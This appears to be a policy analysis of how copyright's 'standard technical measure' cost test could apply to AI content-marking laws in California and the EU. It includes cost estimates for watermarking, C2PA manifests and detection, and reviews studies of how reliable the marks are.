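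Suppose ten video sites would each have to spend $200,000 a year to support a fingerprinting tool. One site has annual revenue of $2 billion, and the other nine have $600,000 each. The tool would cost each small site a third of its revenue. If a court considers that substantial, it must hold that the tool is not a standard technical measure, so even the largest site may ignore it. If the court looks only at the largest site, the tool qualifies, and the nine small sites must support it or lose their safe harbor.

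The example assumes that each site has to run the tool, which the Copyright Office does not think section 512(i) requires.

It is also unclear who must prove the costs. In *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, the Second Circuit made the copyright owner prove that an STM exists. Because limb (C) is part of the definition of an STM, the owner would presumably have to show that the costs are not substantial, even though the service has the cost figures.

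### Whose cost, and compared with what?

The Motion Picture Association and the Organization for Transformative Works, a fan fiction group, rarely agree about copyright, but both told the Copyright Office that costs and burdens vary from case to case. That is a reason to judge them separately for each service. However, a definition that produced different results for each service would hardly describe a standard.

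Judging costs across the whole industry would give a single answer but could hide the burden on small companies. In the example, the ten sites would together spend $2 million, only about 0.1% of their combined revenue, but nine of them could not afford the cost.

Several copyright owners' groups wanted to compare the cost with the amount of infringement on each service. A $200,000 tool would cost $2 per infringing upload on a site with 100,000 of them a year, but $20,000 per upload on a site with only ten.

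The Copyright Alliance accepted that a service's size and function could count, but argued that revenue or staff numbers alone were not enough, because a service with little money could then be a haven for infringement and still escape the duty. Engine, the startup group, agreed that size is a poor guide to infringement, since a service may host huge amounts of content and receive few complaints.

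Engine stressed that a service with few complaints can have a person review each one, and cited a survey in which about a third of services received fewer than 100 takedown notices a year. Expensive software would achieve little for such a service. The Copyright Alliance was more concerned about small services with a lot of piracy, which might have to pay for a measure they could barely afford.

### The Copyright Office's factors

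The Copyright Office proposed a list of cost factors but named only one, the amount of infringement on a service. It expected this factor to ease the pressure on services with little infringement and encourage the use of STMs where they would do the most good.

The proposal does not fit easily into limb (C), which defines a measure, because the amount of infringement is a fact about a service. If the fingerprinting tool is worthwhile for one video site and pointless for another, the amount of infringement on each site does not settle whether the tool is a standard technical measure.

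To get around this problem, the Copyright Alliance suggested that the people setting a standard could also decide when a service has to accommodate it, for example after a certain number of takedown requests in a given period. The measure would then be a standard technical measure for everyone, but only some services would have to accommodate it. A service can also count its takedown requests more easily than it can predict how a judge will weigh a list of factors.

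Engine objects to rules that depend on a company's circumstances mainly because of the cost of litigation, since a court usually cannot decide disputed facts until both sides have gathered evidence. In *Adler v. Her Campus Media* (2019), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a case on safe-harbor grounds before the parties had done so.

Engine also pointed to Veoh, a video startup that launched in 2005. Universal Music sued it in 2007, and the case lasted until 2013. Veoh won because it had met the safe harbor's conditions, but it had filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

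This is a strong objection to adding more conditions to the safe harbor. It is weaker against a list of factors for limb (C), because the word "substantial" already requires evidence about costs. With a list, the parties would at least know which evidence matters. But unless Congress also said how much weight each factor carries, a startup still could not be sure of the answer until a court ruled.

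### Feasibility, cost and size in AI marking laws

The marking laws limit their burdens in several ways. The table shows whom each limit excuses and whether the standard survives.

| Limit | Whom it excuses | Effect on the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Section 512(i): no "substantial costs" or "substantial burdens" | Every service, if the measure fails the test | The measure is not an STM |
| California: "to the extent technically feasible" | A company, for whatever part it cannot do | None |
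| EU AI Act: "costs of implementation" | An AI provider, from unduly expensive methods | None, but the provider's marks may be less robust |
| EU Code of Practice: relief for small firms | A small signatory, from part of the Code's requirements | None |
| California: more than 2,000,000 monthly users | Smaller platforms, from all the platform duties | None |

SB 1000 requires AI providers to mark content "to the extent it is technically feasible" (CalMatters, 2026). The act it amends had required the mark to convey its details only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A provider could have argued that an expensive method was feasible but not reasonable. Without the word "reasonable", cost is a weaker excuse, though a court might still find that a ruinously expensive method is not feasible in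 practice.

In the AGORA text of AB 853, the ban on platforms stripping provenance data applies only to the extent that compliance is feasible, but their duty to detect that data has no such limit. The text leaves unclear whether feasibility depends on the best available technology or on the company's own abilities. A platform with no C2PA engineers might be unable to preserve a manifest that another company could preserve easily.

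Lawmakers can also address feasibility by giving companies more time to comply. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that AB 853's author agreed to delay device makers' duties by two years because the technology for marking some recordings was still developing. The Consumer Technology Association had objected that the bill would impose duties before companies had the tools to comply. A delay helps only if the tools will soon become cheaper.

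Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act lets an AI provider consider the "costs of implementation" when judging how robust its marks must be, but cost does not excuse it from marking. A startup might be able to justify using an existing video watermark instead of paying to develop a slightly stronger one, but it could not leave its videos unmarked.

The AI Act gives no figure for these costs either. According to the European Commission, national authorities will individually assess the methods of companies that do not sign the Code of Practice. Two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same expense.

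The Code lets AI providers with fewer than 1,000,000 monthly users charge for very heavy use of a detector. The law firm Freshfields notes that they can do so only if there are "substantial operational costs". "Substantial" is no clearer here than in section 512(i), but the ambiguity matters much less because it affects one company's charges, not the whole standard.

The Code also requires signatories to document how they comply. PLMJ, another law firm, notes that this requirement depends on a signatory's size and resources. A startup may therefore be able to keep simpler records than Google, but it still has to mark its output.

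SB 1000 removed the 1,000,000-user threshold for AI providers, so a student who puts a small image generator online now has the same basic duty as Google. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 1000 lets providers rely on someone else's verification tool, so the student doesn't have to build one if a suitable one exists.

The platform duties still apply only to services that "exceeded 2,000,000 unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months". This is the easiest limit to apply, since the operator of a forum with 40,000 users can tell without a lawyer that it is exempt.

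The threshold is less helpful to growing companies. Engine warned that one viral post can cause a brief surge in a small service's users. If California's wording means that a single month above 2,000,000 users is enough, such a service could have the duties of a large platform for the next year. Engine also argued that thresholds encourage startups to stay small or sell to larger competitors. Its example was the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which exempts some services from its filtering rules only while they are under three years old and have less than €10 million in revenue. They lose part of this relief once they pass five million monthly visitors.

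User numbers are also a poor guide to how much money a platform has. A volunteer-run file-sharing site with three million monthly users would have to comply, while a new social app with 500,000 users would be exempt even if a very rich company owned it.

### Four companies under the specimen clause

The specimen clause for AI marks extends limb (C) to AI providers as well as platforms. How this limit would work depends on what each company has to do.

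A large AI provider would find it hard to show that the cost of a standard is substantial. The relevant cost is only what the standard adds, and a provider that operates in California and the EU must already mark its output. If its present system costs $200,000 a year and the standard requires a $10,000 change of format, the relevant cost is $10,000. If existing costs counted, the provider could cite the same $200,000 against every new standard.

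**A publisher of open-weight models** can include watermarking software at little cost but cannot stop users from switching it off, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own computer. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (Lisinska and Castro, 2024) gives this as one reason why a missing watermark does not show that a person made the content.

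If a standard required the publisher to guarantee that every copy of its model kept adding marks, the publisher could not comply at any cost. The limit on substantial costs and burdens is part of the definition of a standard technical measure, so that requirement could disqualify the standard for OpenAI and Google as well. The publisher's duty should end once it has released the model with marking switched on and told users how to keep it working.

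SB 1000 moves partly in this direction, because a provider has to act only against an "identifiable" licensee, and the publisher of a freely downloadable model often doesn't know who uses it. TechNet, a technology industry group, still complained that the bill left developers with the burden of policing licensees. California's separate rule for websites that host models could apply to an edited copy uploaded for others to use, but not to a private copy on someone's own computer.

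A cost can be high in dollars but small compared with a large platform's revenue. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures a day and preserving each manifest costs a tenth of a cent. It would pay $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A large social network could probably afford that, though a small company could not. A large platform would have a better objection if the standard required it to send every picture to 20 detectors before publication, because the delay could be a substantial burden on its systems even if every query were free.

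A small forum may depend on software that someone else wrote. If the software deletes metadata whenever it resizes a picture, the volunteers who run the forum may not know how to change it. Hiring a programmer could cost several thousand dollars, or the forum could pay nothing if the software's developer releases a free update. As Creative Commons and the EFF told the Copyright Office, small companies may lack the resources to deploy a technology even if its owner licenses it on fair terms.

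The Copyright Office's infringement factor is hard to apply to the forum. A service can estimate infringement from the takedown notices it receives, but nobody sends the forum a notice for each AI-generated picture. The forum could count those pictures only by checking for marks, which is part of the expense it wants to avoid. The number of people who view the forum's pictures would be an easier measure of how useful compliance would be.

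### Costs to users and people wrongly flagged

Section 512(i) protects only service providers from substantial costs. A copyright filter that was free for service providers but wrongly blocked thousands of musicians from posting their own songs would still pass limb (C). The specimen clause also covers AI providers' costs, but not costs to users or to people whose work a mark misrepresents.

While lawmakers were considering SB 1000, Disability Rights California raised the example of people with ALS or cerebral palsy who speak through AI voice tools. A mark on this speech could lead others to treat the speaker's own words as synthetic, and could reveal that the speaker has a disability. The AI provider might bear almost none of this burden.

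The final version of SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until January 1, 2029. After that, the mark must indicate whether the system is one of these. That information may stop listeners from mistaking the speech for a fake, but it also suggests that the speaker has a disability.

SB 1000 also avoids some misleading marks on ordinary work. Providers do not have to mark "minor modifications", such as cropping, sharpening or changing the brightness. If a photographer uses an AI tool only to brighten a picture of a real flood, the provider does not have to mark the file as AI-altered. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supports marking, wanted lawmakers to reconsider this exception.

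### A workable factor list

A cost limit in the definition would do little to help the small forum under the specimen clause, because the forum's duty to keep marks available applies whether or not a standard exists. If a court rejected a standard as too expensive, the forum would still have that duty and would lose an easy way to show compliance. Relief for individual companies should therefore be attached to the duty.

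The definition still needs a cost test, but one that considers benefits and everyone affected. The following wording would replace paragraph 4(c) of the specimen clause and add a new paragraph 6:

Paragraph 4(c) requires that the measure impose no costs out of proportion to its benefits on AI providers, platforms, users or people whose content it misidentifies. Paragraph 6 excuses a company from paragraph 1 or 2 to the extent that complying would impose a substantial cost or burden on that company. The agency or court must consider the added cost, beyond what the company already has to spend under other laws; the resources of the company and of any company that controls it; whether free or inexpensive software could do the job; any loss of speed, reliability or security in the company's systems; and how many people see the content that the company generates or distributes. A company with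 more than 2,000,000 monthly users must prove that it is excused, while for a smaller company the agency must prove that it is not.

The threshold in the last paragraph decides only who has to prove whether compliance is too expensive. A company that passes 2,000,000 users can still be excused if it proves that it is, while a small company does not have to pay to prove it. This reduces the litigation problem that Engine described, but a small company may still need a lawyer if the agency challenges it.

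Suppose a standard requires platforms to store the original manifest whenever they resize a picture and to link to it from the smaller copy. A local news forum has 40,000 monthly users, no parent company and an annual budget of $12,000. Its software does not support manifests, and a programmer would charge $15,000 to add support. A large social network would spend $2 million a year to follow the same standard, or 0.01% of its $20 billion revenue.

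If paragraph 4(c) copied limb (C), the forum could argue that the standard was invalid because $15,000 is more than its whole budget. If the forum won, the social network could no longer use the standard to show that it had complied. Under the new wording, the forum's cost would excuse only the forum. The social network would still have to keep marks available, and the standard would remain valid because it helps very many viewers at a modest cost.

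A year later, the forum's software supplier releases a free update that preserves manifests. Installing it takes a volunteer one evening, and the extra storage costs $60 a year. Factors (a) and (c) now count against the forum, so the agency could prove that the forum is no longer excused. If the forum posts a picture of a flooded street after that, it has to keep the manifest available.

The outcome under these factors would be less certain if there were no free update and 1.5 million readers relied on the forum for pictures of local emergencies. The forum's small budget would be a reason to excuse it, but its large audience would make the marks more valuable. The agency could publish examples in advance, but in a case this close, the forum might not know what it had to do until a court decided.

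## What do marking, preserving and checking cost?

Marking an AI-generated picture or storing its C2PA manifest usually costs a tiny fraction of a cent. Changing the software that platforms use to resize and compress files costs much more, as does checking every upload for many incompatible watermarks. A small site would spend far more on programmers and lawyers than on computing. Most published timings come from researchers testing their own methods on different machines, so they indicate rough costs but don't allow exact comparisons.

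### Adding a mark

Some watermarks are part of the process that generates the picture, and *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (2025) reports no extra processing time for this type. Others need a separate step. In *SAMP* (2026), making a picture took 4.35 seconds, including 0.21 seconds for the watermark, which added about 5%. Google's target, described by Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) in *SynthID-Image*, is a watermark that adds a single-digit percentage to image generation time.

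Watermarking costs very little money. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of published methods, puts the cheapest image watermark that met its requirements at about $0.0025 per 1,000 megapixels. At that rate, an AI provider would pay about $25 a day to mark ten million one-megapixel pictures. Watermarking 1,000 hours of audio with Meta's AudioSeal costs about $4.90.

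A poor choice of method can make marking much slower. *PhaseMark* (2026) reports that a method called ZoDiac takes more than seven minutes to watermark a single image, while PhaseMark takes 0.142 seconds. ZoDiac is therefore too slow for a popular image generator, however well its watermark survives editing.

Watermarking a video makes the file bigger, because the watermark adds fine detail that compression software has to preserve. Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) reports that the company's first version needed about 20% more data for the same picture quality. On a 100-megabyte video, that would add 20 megabytes, or about 1,000 times the size of a 20-kilobyte manifest. Meta greatly reduced the increase by choosing more carefully which frames to watermark, but it doesn't give the final figure.

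Someone also has to check that people can't see the watermark. Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 ratings from human reviewers for each method they compared, because automatic quality scores missed obvious flaws. Meta had the same problem with video and had to inspect its results by hand repeatedly. Neither team says what this work cost. A small AI provider can avoid much of it by using a watermark that someone else has already tested, such as one of Meta's open-source watermarks.

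Signing a C2PA manifest takes almost no computing power. Fritz (2026) calls the amount "negligible" in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) supports this with measurements of similar signatures on software packages, which took less than 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) to create and 41 microseconds to check.

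The certificate used for signing may cost more than the signing itself. Fritz warns that certificates can be expensive but gives no price. If one cost $1,000 a year, a provider that signs a million pictures a year would pay a tenth of a cent per picture, while a student whose image generator makes 500 a year would pay $2 per picture. Fritz suggests a shared signing service for small developers, which would spread this cost.

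### Preserving a mark

A C2PA manifest often exceeds 10 kilobytes, according to Fritz, and is sometimes larger than the picture or video it describes. This matters most for small copies, since attaching a 20-kilobyte manifest to a 15-kilobyte thumbnail would more than double the file's size. A platform could avoid this by storing the manifest once and linking to it from every copy.

Fritz notes that many image hosts remove large blocks of metadata to save space. But storage is probably not the main expense for a platform that wants to keep this metadata. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 20-kilobyte manifests for a million pictures would cost 40 cents a month.

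Changing the software that processes uploads is harder. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) tested FFmpeg, a widely used free program for converting video, on files from four companies that use C2PA. Every conversion removed the C2PA manifest, even when FFmpeg only changed the file type without recompressing the video. By default, FFmpeg also removed the tags that China's marking standard requires, but it kept them when the researchers set it to copy the metadata.

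A platform that uses FFmpeg could therefore preserve the Chinese tags by changing a setting. To preserve C2PA manifests, its programmers would have to add more software wherever the platform makes a new copy, including thumbnails, previews and lower-quality versions for slow connections.

Meta's work on video watermarks suggests how much effort such changes can take, although Meta was adding a mark rather than preserving one. Its engineers first ran the watermarking software on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The available GPUs could not compress video, so every frame had to go back to an ordinary processor, which slowed the work. Using only ordinary processors at first took more than twice as long as using GPUs. After much tuning, they came within 5% of the GPUs' speed, and Meta chose them because they were cheaper to operate.

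Watermarks that survive compression spare the platform this work, but they are more expensive to check.

### Checking one file

Checking a manifest means recomputing the file's hash, so larger files take longer. *Modelstamp* (2026) measured this for AI model files, not for C2PA, but the calculation is much the same. Checking took 0.032 seconds for 10 megabytes and 3.3 seconds for a gigabyte. At that speed, a 3-megabyte picture would take about 0.01 seconds.

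The time needed to detect a watermark varies far more:

| Method | Time per image | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ADD, which uses simple arithmetic | 0.00019 seconds | *ADD for Multi-Bit Image Watermarking* (2026) |
| SAMP and PhaseMark | 0.05 seconds | *SAMP*; *PhaseMark* |
| Methods that partly reverse the image generation | About 4 seconds | *PhaseMark* |

The fastest method is about 20,000 times as fast as the slowest. ADD's time is an average from large batches on a powerful GPU, so a company with different equipment would get a different figure. The slow methods must estimate the random noise that the model turned into the picture. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) measured this step at 0.85 images a second on one GPU, or about 1.2 seconds each.

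A watermark that takes no extra computation to add can therefore take a lot to detect. Whether that matters depends on how often people check. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* argues that slow detection is acceptable because adding watermarks is far more common than reading them. Gowal and colleagues expect detection to happen several orders of magnitude more often than watermarks are added, as social networks and search engines check most of what people share. Slow detection is reasonable if only curious viewers check pictures. But if a law made platforms check every upload, the same picture could go through a detector each time somebody reposted it.

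The AI provider chooses the watermark, but under such a law platforms would pay most of the cost of reading it. A provider might pick a method that saves it 0.2 seconds per picture but takes every platform four seconds per upload. A marking standard should therefore limit detection time as well as the time needed to add the mark.

Better software can reduce the computing time that checking takes. *An Efficient and Adaptive Watermark Detection System with Tile-based Error Correction* (2025) reports changes that made one existing detector about 2.4 times as fast, mainly by using the GPU more efficiently. Gowal and colleagues also describe first running a detector that needs little computation, then a more thorough one.

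### How many detectors?

The number of detectors a platform needs is not settled. Google's public detector already covers four companies, and *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that it will "soon" cover Apple's models too. Meta has a separate detector for its own images, according to *Meta’s detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse* (Sarwar, 2026). Many smaller AI providers could each add another.

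Old watermarks add to the number of detectors a platform may need. When a company improves its watermark, pictures with the previous version remain online, so a platform may need to look for both. Five companies with three versions each could mean 15 detectors. Gowal and colleagues warn that supporting several versions takes more computing and complicates decisions about what counts as a match. Google reduced this problem by using one watermark for all its image models, with a message inside it to tell the models apart.

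Fritz thinks that running several companies' detectors is feasible but "could quickly become impractical". A platform that follows the full sequence described by Young and colleagues would also have to do database searches. It would look for a manifest, then a watermark, then a matching fingerprint, and the last two steps each require a search.

The platform then has to tell viewers what it found. *Watermarking and Metadata for GenAI Transparency at Scale* (Hilbert, Greene and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta introduced labels worldwide using C2PA data, another metadata standard and known watermarks. Users disagreed with Meta about which AI edits were important enough to label and how to word the labels, so the company changed its approach. The abstract gives no cost, but a platform should expect to pay for translation, user research and at least one redesign.

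### A large platform and a small forum

Official estimates include little about what companies would spend. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 853* (2025), an analysis of the bill that created California's platform duties, covers only public costs. The state's Department of Justice expected to need about $1 million or less, for two lawyers, an analyst and a legal secretary. An eight-hour day in court costs the state about $10,500 in staff time.

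The following example compares a platform that receives 100 million pictures a day with a forum that receives 3,000. It uses these published figures:

- A watermark detector takes 0.05 seconds per picture, as in *SAMP* and *PhaseMark*.
- A manifest check takes 0.01 seconds, based on *Modelstamp*.
- A GPU costs $1 an hour and an ordinary processor 17 cents, the approximate prices implied by the benchmark of watermarking methods.

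The remaining figures are assumptions. Every picture has a 20-kilobyte manifest (Fritz says manifests often exceed 10 kilobytes), and storing a terabyte costs $20 a month. The large platform spends $1 million on manifest software, labels and legal advice, plus $100,000 to connect each detector. The forum spends $20,000 on the same software, labels and advice, plus $4,000 per detector.

The large platform needs about 1,390 GPU-hours a day to run one detector and 2 terabytes of new storage a day for the manifests. The forum needs two and a half minutes of GPU time and 60 megabytes a day. The table shows the cost over the first year.

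| First-year cost | Large platform, 1 detector | Large platform, 20 detectors | Forum, 1 detector | Forum, 20 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting watermarks | $507,000 | $10.1 million | $15 | $304 |
| Checking manifests | $17,000 | $17,000 | $1 | $1 |
| Storing manifests | $88,000 | $88,000 | $3 | $3 |
| Connecting detectors | $100,000 | $2 million | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Manifest software, labels and legal advice | $1 million | $1 million | $20,000 | $20,000 |
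| **Total** | **$1.7 million** | **$13.2 million** | **$24,000** | **$100,000** |

With 20 detectors, computing is the large platform's biggest expense. Its total cost is still less than 0.1% of revenue for a social network that earns $20 billion a year. The forum's computing and storage cost $19 with one detector and $308 with 20, so cheaper chips would save it little. Free software that already supports manifests would save it much more.

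The example probably overstates the cost of manifests, since most uploads will not have one. It leaves out staff to handle complaints and maintain the software. It also leaves out video, which could change the result. If 10% of the large platform's uploads were one-minute videos and a detector checked one frame per second, each video would take three seconds to check. The daily total for one detector would rise from 1,390 GPU-hours to about 9,600.

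The choice of watermark has an even larger effect. If the single detector took four seconds per picture, the large platform would pay about $41 million a year for computing, even without any videos. At ADD's speed, it would pay about $2,000.

If C2PA's specification is the only one that qualifies under California's platform rule, a platform may need to check only manifests, which costs $17,000 a year in the example. The platform would have to pay for 20 detectors if a law or its own policy required it to look for every company's watermark.

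Google said in 2018 that it had invested more than $100 million in Content ID, a system it built for YouTube. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of reading AI marks, because Content ID does much more than detect matches.

### What a shared standard would save

If all AI providers used a watermark that one detector could read, the large platform in the example would save $11.5 million in the first year and the forum would save $76,000. Most of the platform's saving would be in computing, while nearly all of the forum's would be in programmers' time.

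The EU's options for making detectors work together would save different amounts. The figures below are for the large platform checking for 20 AI providers' watermarks. The third row assumes that 10% of pictures have both a watermark and a signpost naming the right detector. It leaves out the cost of reading the signposts.

| Arrangement | Watermark checks per day | Computing per year | Connections to build |
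|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate detectors | 2 billion | $10.1 million | 20 |
| 20 detectors with a standard API | 2 billion | $10.1 million | 1 |
| Public signposts | 10 million | $51,000 | Up to 20 |
| One shared detector | 100 million | $507,000 | 1 |

A standard API would help the forum most, because the forum would need only one connection. Signposts would reduce the large platform's computing bill by more than 99%. Combining the two would give both kinds of saving.

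The shared detector saves computing only if it can read every watermark in a single pass. If a consortium put 20 detectors behind one web address, it would still have to pay for 2 billion checks a day. The platform's bill might fall, but the consortium would have to recover the money from its members or through fees.

A shared standard would do less to reduce the cost of preserving manifests. C2PA already provides a common format, but the large platform still has to change its own conversion software. The cheapest solution is for the developers of common tools such as FFmpeg to add manifest support once, so that thousands of sites can install an update instead of each paying a programmer.

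## Are the marks reliable enough to be made standard?

The best image and video watermarks survive ordinary editing well enough for a first standard, but text watermarks do not. Simply changing the playback speed can defeat a leading audio watermark. Platforms also label only some of the marked files that people upload. Section 512(i) does not help with these problems, because it does not require a standard technical measure (STM) to be effective.

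### Robustness, false positives, forgery and interoperability

A standard technical measure must have the right purpose, broad consensus, fair terms and a tolerable cost, but it doesn't have to be accurate. A fingerprinting tool that missed half of all copied songs could qualify. Congress may have thought an accuracy test unnecessary because copyright owners had their own reasons to insist on tools that worked, but AI providers and platforms have fewer reasons to insist on reliable marks.

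California's act and the EU's AI Act both call for durable marks, but neither specifies what the marks must survive or what share of them must do so. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) accept that a law can omit such details, as the US Clean Air Act does by leaving pollution limits to the Environmental Protection Agency. They object that nobody has yet supplied the numbers for watermarks. The EU's Code of Practice leaves AI providers to test with their own methods until common benchmarks exist.

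Robustness is a mark's ability to survive changes to the file. Fritz points out that robustness has to be judged against particular changes. A watermark that survives compression may disappear when somebody crops the picture. If a standard requires only that marks be "robust", each company can choose the tests it expects to pass.

A false positive occurs when a detector reports a mark in a file that never had one. If a detector misses the watermark on an AI-generated picture of a flooded street, viewers know no less than they would without the detector. But if it flags a genuine photograph of a flood as AI-generated, viewers may ignore a real emergency and believe the photographer faked the picture.

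Forgery means deliberately making a file appear to have a mark it should not have. Tests on ordinary files will not reveal a detector's vulnerability to forgery. According to Fritz, the more changes a detector tolerates, the more likely it is to accept something that only resembles a genuine mark.

Interoperability means that one company's software can read another company's marks. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, C2PA's list of methods for reconnecting a file with its lost manifest had 53 entries in September 2026, 44 of them watermarks. A platform is unlikely to support them all, so it may be unable to read a working watermark.

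### Five outputs of each type

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday generated five watermarked pieces each of text, audio, images and video. They made two edited copies of each piece and ran a detector on the originals and the copies. They had GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise the text. They sped up the audio and video by a quarter or added noise, and compressed the images or added noise.

The detectors found the watermark in 9 of 10 text and audio originals but only 1 of 20 edited copies. They found it in all 10 image and video originals and 19 of 20 edited copies.

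The study tested only five files per edit, so one different result would change a detection rate by 20 percentage points. It also had to use substitutes for the systems most people use. Outsiders cannot see detection scores for Gemini, so the researchers tested SynthID-Text, the open version of Google's text watermark, on a smaller Google model. Meta has not said which watermarks it adds to images and video in its own products, so they tested two that it has published, PixelSeal and VideoSeal.

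The paper also reports a much larger run, with about 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked outputs for each method. This time the researchers set each detector to flag about 1% of the unwatermarked outputs before any editing.

| Content and edit | Watermarks found before editing | Watermarks found after editing | Unwatermarked outputs flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, paraphrased | 86.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
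| Text, summarised | 86.6% | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| Audio, sped up | 100% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Audio, noise added | 100% | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| Images, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Images, noise added | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Video, sped up | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Video, noise added | 100% | 97.8% | 1.4% |

The larger run supports the first result for images and video, although its added noise was milder. The audio results differed. In the small test, the detector missed the watermark in four of five noisy clips. In the larger run, with a lower threshold for calling a clip watermarked, it found 93.4% of them, which suggests that the published threshold caused much of the problem. A standard should therefore fix the threshold as well as the watermark. Otherwise, two companies using the same method could disagree about whether a file is watermarked.

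The figures for summarised text are the worst in the table. The detector flagged almost as many summaries of unwatermarked text as of watermarked text, so a flag on a summary is very weak evidence that the original was watermarked. But all the text came from an AI model, so the test does not show how often the detector would wrongly flag human writing.

People also pass one chatbot's text through another. When Nemecek and colleagues had a second model paraphrase watermarked passages, the original watermark remained detectable in only 5% to 7% of them. When the second model added its own watermark, a detector found the new watermark in about 40% of them. A single paraphrase by a model that adds no watermark can therefore remove most of the evidence that a machine wrote the text, even if nobody is trying to hide it.

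### Larger tests and rarer errors

Other tests of text watermarks are no more encouraging. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed an open version of SynthID-Text from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 (5.4%) unwatermarked paraphrases of human writing.

Computer code is even harder to watermark reliably. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, found that detecting SynthID-Text in code was little better than guessing. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that code usually carries a weaker watermark than a story because the model has less choice of words.

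Image watermark detectors can produce false positives. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings* tested several versions of one method, TrustMark, whose detectors reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures. The paper recommends checking for the specific message expected in a picture instead of accepting any valid message. An AI provider can do that if all its pictures contain the same message. It is harder if each picture has its own identifier, because an outsider checking the picture does not know which one to expect.

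OpenAI's public checker did better in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), where it found no SynthID watermark in any of 200 real images. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of real images would still have about a 13% chance of passing the same test. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings* calculates that a tester would need 3,688 unrelated files without one false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Its own benchmark had only 85 images, 46 audio clips and six videos for this purpose.

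The same benchmark also found that some watermarks produced different bits on two common types of processor, because the machines converted colours differently. A standard would therefore have to specify how colours are converted, or the same picture could pass on one computer and fail on another.

*Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) reports that AI tools that edit a picture according to a typed instruction can erase its watermark completely, and that retraining the detector on up to 3,200 edited pictures did not restore detection. An editor designed to preserve the watermark raised detection to between 97.8% and 100%. A test that covers only compression and cropping would miss this problem, which the companies that make editing tools would have to fix.

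These tests mostly cover ordinary handling rather than determined attacks. Someone with unlimited resources can remove any watermark, so Nemecek and colleagues exclude that attacker from their proposed tests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that manifests do not prove that content is authentic. Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. A standard can require marks to survive normal use but should not promise that they will stop every deception.

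### False alarms among 100 million files

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms if most files are human-made. Suppose a platform receives 100 million files, of which 10 million are AI-made and marked. Its detector catches 90% of those, or 9 million.

If the detector also flags 0.1% of the 90 million human-made files, it produces 90,000 false alarms, and 99% of the files it flags are AI-generated. If it flags 1% of the human-made files instead, it produces 900,000 false alarms, and that share falls to 91%.

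The table adds the lowest TrustMark error rate and a case in which only 1% of the files are AI-made.

| Human-made files wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 10% of files are AI-made | Flags that are right if 1% are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 5.9% | 63% | 13% |

The same detector is therefore less trustworthy on a site where AI-made files are rare, such as an archive of old photographs, than on a site with many AI-made files.

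Using many detectors adds false alarms. If a platform ran 20 detectors and each wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of 90 million human-made files, the platform would have 1.8 million false alarms. If 10% of all files were AI-made, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 99% with one detector to 83% with 20. One shared detector with a 0.1% error rate would avoid the added false alarms and save money.

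A 99% success rate does not help an artist whose painting is among the 90,000. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when they mislabel a person's own work as AI-generated.

### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, and reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and most of the platforms did better.

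Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a smaller test that September with 17 files from ten AI tools. Platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table compares these results with those of Indicator's March test, reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Platform | Labelled in March | Labelled in September |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
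| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

The two tests used different tools and files, so the higher figures in September do not prove that platforms improved. Some labels are also easy to miss because Instagram and YouTube show them only in a post's description, which takes a click or two to reach.

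A label may be missing because the AI provider didn't mark the file, because the platform lost the mark, or because the platform read the mark and decided not to show it. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI site, even though Meta sits on C2PA's Steering Committee. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator that platforms sometimes read C2PA data for internal purposes without showing it to users.

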